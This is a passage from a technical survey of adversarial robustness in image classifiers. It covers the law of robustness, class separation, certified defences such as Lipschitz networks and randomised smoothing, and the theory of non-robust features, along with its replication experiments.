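apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Inputs have a typical length of about 1 here, so an L of around 1 counts as smooth.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If all 3,072 values per image count towards d, then nd is about 154 million. Ignoring the other factors, L must be at least 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters and at least 3.9 for one with 10 million. This lower bound falls to 1 only at 154 million parameters. Fitting the labels smoothly takes roughly nd parameters, about d times the roughly n needed just to fit them.

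### Why small networks must be steep

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, either 1 or −1. To fit them, a function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data, must be 1 on about half the images and −1 on the rest. But isoperimetry keeps the function's values close to their average, so it takes at least one of these two values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). It must take that value on about n/2 independent images, so the chance that it fits all the labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

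For CIFAR-10 and an L of 10, the exponent nd/L² is about 1.5 million, so a family of functions needs about e^(1,500,000) members before it is likely to contain one that fits. Rounding each of p parameters to a fine grid makes the family finite, with roughly e^p members, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The family therefore needs about 1.5 million parameters. Setting p equal to nd/L² and solving for L gives L = √(nd/p).

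The other two conditions rule out exceptions. Without label noise, a small family might contain a smooth function that classifies everything correctly. Without a limit on the size of the parameters, a single enormous number could encode a list of all smooth functions. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with one parameter that works this way, though its activation function is too complicated for them to describe explicitly.

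The noise condition also means that the law does not apply if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise. Fitting noise also tilted the boundary in Tanay and Griffin's task with half-black and half-white images. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one does not avoid the law, because the small network is subject to nearly the same bound.

The bound is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, so a function can fit every training label with a separate smooth bump around each point. Storing the positions and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, and the function's slope stays at a moderate constant however large n and d are. But this construction memorises the training data, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training would find a smooth solution or that one would work on new images.

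For deep networks, the law permits a somewhat smaller Lipschitz constant L as the number of layers grows. This dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of spectral norms is polynomially bounded.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with results by Madry and colleagues, who had adversarially trained networks of various sizes on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, because the digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the law then requires between 1 million and 10 million parameters. Under the classical rule of one parameter per example, tens of thousands would be enough.

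They called this comparison highly speculative. They had to guess the effective dimension and the noise level. Their theorem also concerns ℓ2 distances and the fit to training data, while the experiments measured ℓ∞ robustness on test images. A tenfold range for the effective dimension made rough agreement fairly easy to reach.

For ImageNet, they counted 14 million images with about 200,000 values each and assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than 200,000. By this estimate, a robust network would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the ImageNet networks trained for robustness at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. They raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet because networks were too small.

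Wang and colleagues' ImageNet model later reached 71.0% robust accuracy with only a billion parameters. The same estimate, applied to the number of images the model learned from, would be trillions of parameters. The ImageNet estimate is therefore a poor guide to the size needed for substantial robustness. The result doesn't refute the law itself, because the law restricts only networks that fit label noise, and a network that sees so many images may never do so.

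### Dropping isoperimetry

Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, removed this condition and allowed any distribution of inputs of length at most 1. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant then drops to the order of √(n/p). The factor √d disappears because a smooth function on an arbitrary distribution need not stay as close to its average as it would under isoperimetry.

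Under this weaker law, a number of parameters comparable to the number of images might be enough for a smooth fit. Wu and colleagues argued that this matches practice better, with about a million parameters for CIFAR-10 and 10 million to 100 million for ImageNet. Their ImageNet figure is hard to reconcile with Bubeck and Sellke's view that networks up to ten times larger were still too small. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as robust. The weaker lower bound also no longer rules out smaller networks, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient.

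Wu and colleagues proved a separate bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for every function, however many parameters it has. The bound arises because, as more noisy examples crowd into the space, close neighbours end up with different labels. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004 if d is 3,072 and only 1.7 if the effective dimension is 20, so this crowding is unlikely to explain why image classifiers are vulnerable.

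### Extensions to classifiers and to attacked test images

The original law concerns functions with a continuous output. A classifier's answer jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. von Berg and colleagues replaced the constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They assumed isoperimetry, and also that every classifier in the family has some minimum error rate on the full distribution. They proved that a classifier whose training error is clearly below this minimum has a class stability of at most the order of

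√(p/(nd))

when p is at least n and d is large. If p is about equal to n, the average distance is of order 1/√d for inputs of length 1, the same scale as for a linear classifier whose weights are unrelated to the image. For this result, they assumed a finite family of classifiers and defined p as the logarithm of its size. For continuously adjustable networks, they proved a similar limit on the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, which does not change when all the logits are multiplied by ten.

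They trained networks of different widths until each classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. They then estimated each image's distance to the decision boundary by attacking it with increasing budgets until the network's answer changed. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had boundaries further from the images, and the distance rose along with test accuracy. On artificial data, width helped less when the data was less concentrated, as the role of isoperimetry would suggest.

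These results match the direction the law predicts but do not closely test its formula. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks had a test accuracy of only about 50%, and their class stability includes the distances for images they already misclassified.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, asked what the law implies for error on attacked test images. Suppose a function has Lipschitz constant L and a squared error of R on clean training data. An attacker who can move an input by ρ can raise the training error to at most (√R + Lρ)². On new data, the error cannot be lower than the noise σ², so the difference between the two is at least

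σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.09, R = 0.01, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the guaranteed difference is 0.05. Without an attack it is larger, at 0.08. The difference therefore reflects ordinary overfitting, which persists under attack, and the attack does not add to it.

More and colleagues derived limits on L from this difference. For all smooth functions together, the limit was of order n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues had found. For only those functions with a small error under attack, it also depended on the size of the perturbation. Neither limit involves the number of parameters. More and colleagues did no experiments.

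### Image classes are far apart

A robust classifier would be impossible if images of different classes were closer together than the perturbations it must resist. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distances between images with different labels in four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine.

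| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures leave out a few duplicated images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy ones in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. All the remaining distances are more than twice the budget, so the regions an attacker can reach from two images of different classes never overlap.

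Yang and colleagues then proved that any data separated in this way has a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Let 2r be the smallest distance between classes. For each class i, calculate the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class and divide by r:

f_i(x) = dist(x, class i) / r

The classifier chooses the class with the lowest value. For an image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the image a distance of a changes each value by at most a/r, so no perturbation shorter than r can change the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, and a perturbation of 8/255 would leave the correct class's value at 0.30 or less and the others at 1.70 or more.

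Constructing this classifier requires every possible image in each class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, which can misclassify a test image that is 0.22 from the closest training image of another class and even further from the closest of its own. Separation is also easy to satisfy in the ℓ∞ norm, since two photographs are at least 0.22 apart if a single pixel value differs by 0.22.

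Separation is consistent with the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke's random points are also far apart, and smooth functions can fit them whatever their labels. The separation theorem shows that a smooth classifier exists, and the law sets a minimum number of parameters for describing one when the labels are noisy.

To test whether ordinary networks can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues included the test images in adversarial training. The networks then correctly classified 99.98% of attacked test images on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation budgets. A standard CIFAR-10 network is therefore large enough to fit all 60,000 images robustly, at least against the attack they used. Limited network size therefore cannot explain the low robust accuracy on new test images.

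### What training fails to find

Yang and colleagues also compared training methods that used only the training images. Gradient regularisation penalises the slope of the loss at each image. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and its attacked version. Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 and a ten-step PGD attack. Local sensitivity is the largest change in outputs per unit of ℓ∞ distance that Yang and colleagues found within the budget, averaged over test images.

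| Training method | Clean test accuracy | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on attacked test images | Local sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13.1 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8.1 |

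More robust networks were generally less sensitive, but gradient regularisation made a network almost as smooth as adversarial training did and gave only half the robust accuracy. This makes sense if robustness depends on sensitivity relative to the margin. Part of the drop from 426 may also come from smaller logits, because robust networks are less confident.

The clearest failure is in generalizing from training images to test images. Adversarial training produced a network that resisted attack on 93.5% of the images it had seen but on only 43.5% of new ones. For TRADES, dropout narrowed the gap from 43 to 26 percentage points and slightly raised test accuracy both with and without attack. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy in robust networks comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

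Yang and colleagues' evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the distances between classes do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness on these datasets, and that standard networks can represent a robust solution when trained on the test images and their labels. The 50,000 training photographs may still be too few to find a solution that is robust on new images, whatever the training method. The most robust CIFAR-10 network, which was also trained on generated images, is more accurate on clean images than Yang and colleagues' ordinary network.

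The separation between the dataset's images also doesn't determine how people would label the perturbed images in between. A human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that some of these no longer fit their original labels. If so, a classifier that kept the original label for all of them would be perfectly robust by the usual measure but would sometimes disagree with people.

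## Certified bounds for a single image

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size, called the certified radius, can change a network's answer for a particular image. Surviving PGD is weaker evidence of robustness, because a better attack may still succeed.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. As *LiST* (2026) points out, true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

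A certificate shows that a network's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If a network confidently calls a cat a dog, a certificate guarantees only that it will also call every nearby image a dog. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because a formula gives the exact distance from an image to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

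### The Lipschitz certificate

Suppose the list of logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most L in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation δ then changes the logits by a total length of at most L · ‖δ‖. For a given length, the margin falls most when the change lowers the correct class's logit and raises the rival's by equal amounts. Each then moves by 1/√2 of the length, so the margin falls by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. A margin of M therefore stays positive as long as

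‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L)

For the cat picture with a margin of 1.3, an L of 2 gives a certified radius of 1.3/2.83, or 0.46. If the margin actually falls by 2.6 per unit of distance, the boundary is 0.5 away and the certificate is nearly exact. If the only available bound on L is 100 times too large, the certified radius drops to 0.0046, a little more than a one-level change in a single pixel value, even though the boundary is still 0.5 away.

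Useful certificates therefore need networks whose Lipschitz bound is small and accurate. Most designs keep each layer's weight matrix orthogonal or nearly so. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so the product of the layers' bounds overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant much less than it does in an ordinary network.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to make weight matrices orthogonal. Designers can penalise departures from orthogonality, which brings the matrices close but does not guarantee exact orthogonality. They can also calculate the weights with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or restrict each training step to orthogonal matrices. The loss must also reward large margins, or the certified bounds will be valid but close to zero.

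On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

The method has practical limits. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Programming errors can also invalidate a proof. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler, Syeda and Murray in which a certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. A common way of estimating spectral norms also approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes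 L too small and the certified radius too large.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a classifier built from any network, however large. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the radius that is now standard. They start with a base classifier and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns whichever class the base classifier chooses most often for these noisy copies. If the most common class A has probability pA and the runner-up B has probability pB, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

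R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as in the bound for spheres.

To derive this, consider moving the image by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The value of pA shows how often the base classifier answered A in the old cloud, but not where. Cohen and colleagues showed that in the worst case, the region where it answers A ends at a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That boundary starts Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations ahead of the cloud's centre, and the move reduces this lead by ‖δ‖/σ. The probability of A therefore stays at or above

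Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹. By the same argument, the probability of B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as the first value is larger than the second, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28. The radius is then 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. In the worst case, both probabilities reach 0.5 at that distance.

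The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 norm of 28, about the same as the image's. But it is spread over 3,072 directions, so its typical size along the attacker's direction is only 0.5.

Brau and colleagues also derive the radius from a Lipschitz bound. For any base classifier, applying Φ⁻¹ to a smoothed probability gives a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ. The gap between the values for A and B therefore shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by this rate gives R. Smoothing is thus a form of Lipschitz certificate in which the noise level σ sets the constant.

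Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. The number of copies also limits the certified radius. Even if the network classifies every copy the same way, the radius can be at most about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and about 3.2σ with 10,000.

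A smoothed classifier is accurate only if its base classifier is accurate on noisy inputs. Głuch and Urbanke illustrated this with two classes that fill separate discs of radius 1 in a plane. Their base classifier gives one label inside the left disc and the other label everywhere else, so it makes no errors. With σ = 1.5, most noisy copies of any point land outside the left disc, so the smoothed classifier gives every point the same label and is wrong half the time.

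Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. A more recent approach uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image. The denoiser's mistakes become a problem at larger radii, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025).

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured the trade-off in choosing σ for diffusion-based smoothing on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 noisy copies per image.

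| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, which is 3.2 × 0.25 = 0.8. Sun and colleagues reduced the trade-off by using a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The certificate holds only within the radius where both the chosen σ and the predicted class provably stay the same. After fine-tuning, the system had 70.5% clean accuracy and certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.8% at radius 1.25.

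### Interval and relaxation bounds

Other methods calculate what a network can output over the whole allowed region. Interval bound propagation gives each pixel value a range of plus or minus ε and carries the ranges through the network one layer at a time. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The image is certified if the correct logit's lowest possible value is above every other logit's highest. These ranges are often too wide because the method treats a and b as independent, although they depend on the same pixels and may not reach their extremes together. Linear relaxations keep track of some of this dependence by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. Complete verifiers split the problem into cases, according to which ReLUs are on or off, until they find a proof or a counterexample. Their worst-case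 running time grows exponentially with network size. Networks can also be trained to be easy to certify by including the bounds in the training loss. Surprisingly, the loosest bounds work best for this. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives some of the strongest recent results. For Lipschitz-constrained networks under the ℓ2 norm, the highest figures appear to come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which trains orthogonal weights directly in networks with up to two billion parameters. Under the ℓ∞ norm, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines interval bounds with guidance from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. The smoothing results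 use a diffusion denoiser.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing (Sun and colleagues) | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Interval bounds (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2% | 65.1% |
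| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Interval bounds (Melis and colleagues) | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing (Sun and colleagues) | 74.4% | 52.4% |

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the Lipschitz network at a radius of 1.0. But it needs thousands of runs per image and leaves a small chance of error, while a Lipschitz certificate needs only one run. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reduces the computation by training one network to replace both the denoiser and the classifier. Its largest model certified 51.2% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 1.0 and 32.6% at 2.0, and took 1 minute 41 seconds per image.

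The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is clearest on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.4%, from SortNet, an older specialised network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The best accuracy under attack is 74.97%, about 35 percentage points higher.

Most of this gap comes from comparing different networks. Melis and colleagues' network has 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. Training a network to be certifiable currently makes it less accurate and less robust than the best adversarially trained networks.

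### Smoothing and ℓ∞ budgets

Gaussian smoothing gives weak guarantees under the ℓ∞ norm when images have many pixels. Cohen and colleagues proved that if pA and pB are all that is known about the base classifier, the certifiable region is exactly an ℓ2 ball. An attacker who changes all d pixel values by ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so the ball needs a radius of at least ε√d to cover this attack.

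An ℓ2 certificate covers an ℓ∞ budget of ε when its radius is at least ε√d, where d is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that radius is 1.74. The system that chooses σ for each image certified only 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, compared with SortNet's 40.4% at 8/255. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values and a budget of 4/255, the required radius is 6.1. A certified radius of 1.0 on such a picture covers an ℓ∞ budget of less than one pixel level.

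Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, but independent noise in each pixel value has the same problem. As in the linear argument, raising every value by ε changes their sum by dε, while noise with standard deviation σ mostly cancels and changes the sum by only about σ√d. When ε√d is several times σ, a base classifier that uses only the sum can give one answer for nearly all noisy copies of the original and another for nearly all noisy copies of the attacked image. Smoothing makes no assumptions that rule out such a classifier, so σ must grow in proportion to ε√d for any independent noise with a finite standard deviation.

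Cohen and colleagues noted that larger images can tolerate more noise, which partly offsets the difficulty of certifying them. Enlarging an image by repeating its pixels makes certification no harder, because the noise it can tolerate grows at the same rate as √d. Certification does get harder when the extra pixels carry fine detail that the classifier needs and the noise destroys.

### What a certificate explains

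A verifier's failure to certify an image does not show that the image has an adversarial example nearby. Melis and colleagues' teacher network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 classified 42.0% of images correctly under AutoAttack, but a leading verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student network was less robust under attack but much easier to certify. Ranking the two by certified accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the teacher has no robustness.

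An ℓ2 certificate can also understate robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations. A Lipschitz-constrained network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) has an ℓ2 certificate of at least 0.42 for 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.43, so these certificates establish robustness to that budget for at most 42.5% of images. Under attack at the same budget, the network classified 68.8% of images correctly.

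A successful certificate rules out vulnerability within its radius, so it is relevant to claims that adversarial examples are inevitable. The attacks of Shamir and colleagues changed an ordinary ImageNet network's answer at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.149. Smoothing certifies correct answers for about half of ImageNet test images at a distance of 1.0, almost seven times as far. High dimension therefore does not force errors to lie as close to most of these images as they do in ordinary networks.

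Neither a certificate nor its absence shows why training produced a particular function. An ordinary network's boundary could be close to an image because of a tilt, leftover random weights or a misleading pattern in the data, and the certified radius would be equally small in each case. To find the cause, researchers have to change something about the training and measure the effect.

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data. Without generated images, enlarging their CIFAR-10 network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images to the larger network's training set raised its certified accuracy to 54.9%. At least for this design, too little training data partly explains the low robustness on new images.

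## Training on mislabelled images and the theory of non-robust features

To test whether the data causes adversarial vulnerability, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained networks on images whose labels look wrong to a person. The networks still classified many ordinary photographs correctly. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class. On their account, networks learn to rely on these patterns, and an adversarial perturbation works by replacing the patterns of one class with those of another.

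### Useful and robustly useful features

In this theory, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes and labels y of 1 or −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

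E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps classify clean images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour robust features.

Linear features show what makes the difference. Let f(x) be a·x/s, where a is a list of weights, s is the standard deviation of a·x, and the images are centred on zero. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that an attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε reduces the feature's usefulness to

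E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖ / s

Suppose two linear features each have a weight vector of length 1 and a usefulness of 0.3, and ε is 0.5. If the images have a standard deviation of 5 along the first feature's direction, that feature's robust usefulness is 0.3 − 0.5/5 = 0.2. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05 along the second feature's direction, its robust usefulness is 0.3 − 0.5/0.05 = −9.7. Non-robust linear features therefore lie along directions in which images vary little.

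Tanay and Griffin's boundaries tilted along the same kind of direction, but that direction carried no information about the class. In the earlier example with two numbers per image, the second number had a standard deviation of 0.001 and averaged 0 in both classes. Suppose it averages −0.002 in one class and 0.002 in the other. The most accurate classifier now gives it a weight of 2,000, compared with 6.25 for the first number. The error rate falls from 0.62% to 0.07%, but the distance from a class average to the boundary falls from 1.00 to 0.005. Removing this tilt would reduce accuracy on new data, so the tilt is not overfitting.

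Ilyas and colleagues analysed classification problems with two normally distributed classes. They proved that adversarial training acts as though the data varied more in every direction than it does, which reduces the weight on low-variance directions most. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a linear classifier can reach perfect test accuracy on normally distributed data even when attacks have left almost all of its training examples mislabelled. This does not happen on CIFAR-10, so results from such simple data can be misleading, and the evidence for the theory has to come from experiments on photographs.

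### Four altered training sets

Ilyas and colleagues made four altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, trained a new network on each in the ordinary way, and tested it on the original test images.

They built the robust set using an adversarially trained network. For each training image x, they recorded the activations in the network's last layer before the logits. They then picked another training image at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x. They gave the altered image x's label. Because the starting image was random, whatever remains of it is unrelated to the label, so the label can be predicted mainly from the features that the robust network uses. If ordinary training on this set gives a robust network, then ordinary training does not produce vulnerable networks on every dataset.

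The non-robust set comes from the same procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The altered images still look much like their random starting images, so most labels seem wrong. This set is a control for the procedure, because if the optimisation itself made networks robust, networks trained on this set would be robust too.

For the random-target set, they chose a class at random for each image and ran 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make an ordinary network classify the image as that class. They then labelled the image with that class. A picture of a cat might be labelled "ship", with only a faint perturbation linking it to the label. Because the classes were chosen at random, the visible object is useless for predicting the labels.

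The fixed-target set differs only in the choice of target, which is always the next class in CIFAR-10's list. Every cat is labelled "deer" and every truck "airplane". The visible object predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that learns this rule will classify a clean image of a cat as a deer and fail the test. To do well, it has to learn from the perturbations and ignore the visible objects.

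In January 2026, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated all four experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, where random guessing would score 10%.

| Training set | What can predict the training label | Original result | 2026 replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | Everything in the image | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Robust set | Mainly features of a robust network | 85.4% | 84.5% |
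| Non-robust set | Mainly features of an ordinary network | 87.7% | 81.5% |
| Random-target set | The perturbation | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Fixed-target set | The perturbation, or the visible object with the wrong name | 43.7% | 33.4% |

The replication's accuracy was close to the original result for the random-target set and about ten percentage points lower for the fixed-target set, though still more than three times the accuracy of guessing. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, where accuracy was 87.9% with the random-target set and 64.4% with the fixed-target set.

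Training on the robust set made networks more robust, as the theory predicts. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 48.2% after training on the robust set, 4.5% after training on the unaltered images, and 0.8% after training on the non-robust set.

Other researchers soon confirmed the main results. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several groups published comments in the online journal *Distill*, and even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended the findings. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extended the theory to medical images.

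### From wrong labels to predictive patterns

Suppose the perturbations exploited only accidents of training. For example, a network might give great weight to a pattern that accompanied dogs in its training photographs by chance. An attack towards "dog" would add this pattern to a picture of a cat, and a second network trained on such pictures with the label "dog" would learn that the pattern means "dog". But the pattern is no more common in clean photographs of dogs than in other clean photographs, so the second network would do no better than guessing on them. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) sets out this reasoning in reply to the *Distill* comments. Networks trained on the relabelled sets in fact do much better than guessing, so at least some of the patterns in the perturbations must also predict the class of clean images.

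As a further control, Ilyas and colleagues made the fixed-target set by attacking an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one. A new network trained on this set scored only 5.8% on the clean test images. When they shifted the test labels in the same way as the training labels, so that "deer" was the right answer for a cat, the score rose to 65.5%, which showed that the network had learned from the visible objects. The network trained on attacks against an ordinary model scored 43.7% with the true labels and only 16.2% with the shifted ones. Its training images contained both visible objects and predictive patterns that people cannot see, and it relied mainly on the patterns.

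The results also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separate collection of similar photographs, where the networks trained on the random-target and fixed-target sets scored 55% and 44%.

The theory also offers an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks trained on different images. Two sets of the same kind of photograph contain the same predictive patterns, so networks trained on them learn similar features and share similar weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. Attacks designed to fool the ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this set. Five architectures make a small sample, but the theory had predicted this relationship.

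In the *Distill* discussion, Eric Wallace objected that the second network might be copying the first. Training one network on another's answers, known as distillation, can pass on knowledge through images that seem unrelated to the task. Wallace showed that a network could learn to read handwritten digits from pictures of clothing labelled by a digit classifier. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network cannot be copying weights, since the effect appears across different architectures. If it is copying features, those features must work on clean images, or the new network would fail on them.

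This reply is convincing, but distillation still limits what the accuracies show, because the attack selects and strengthens patterns that the first network had already learned from correctly labelled images. The 43.7% accuracy shows that a new network can use these patterns once an attack has isolated them, but not how much an ordinary network depends on them when it classifies an unaltered photograph.

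Non-robust features can also cause errors on clean images, since a feature that is useful on average can indicate the wrong class in particular cases. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unperturbed test images that robust models classify better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' mistakes to misleading non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works by changing useful features. A new network trained on adversarial examples designed not to transfer learns almost nothing about clean images, and these examples need a different explanation.

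### Robust features hidden in the perturbation

A perturbation made against an ordinary network might also contain traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether these traces could explain the results.

A feature that equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog is robust to an attack that can change it by at most 0.1. In a random-target set, half the images with each label show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 for both labels before the attack. The attack raises the average to 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and lowers it to −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A new network could learn this small difference and then classify clean cats and dogs perfectly without using any non-robust feature.

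This cannot happen when the labels are swapped systematically. Every image labelled "cat" shows a dog, so the feature goes from −1 to at most −0.9. It is still strongly associated with the wrong label, and a network that relies on it will misclassify clean images. Engstrom and colleagues said they designed the fixed-target set partly for this reason.

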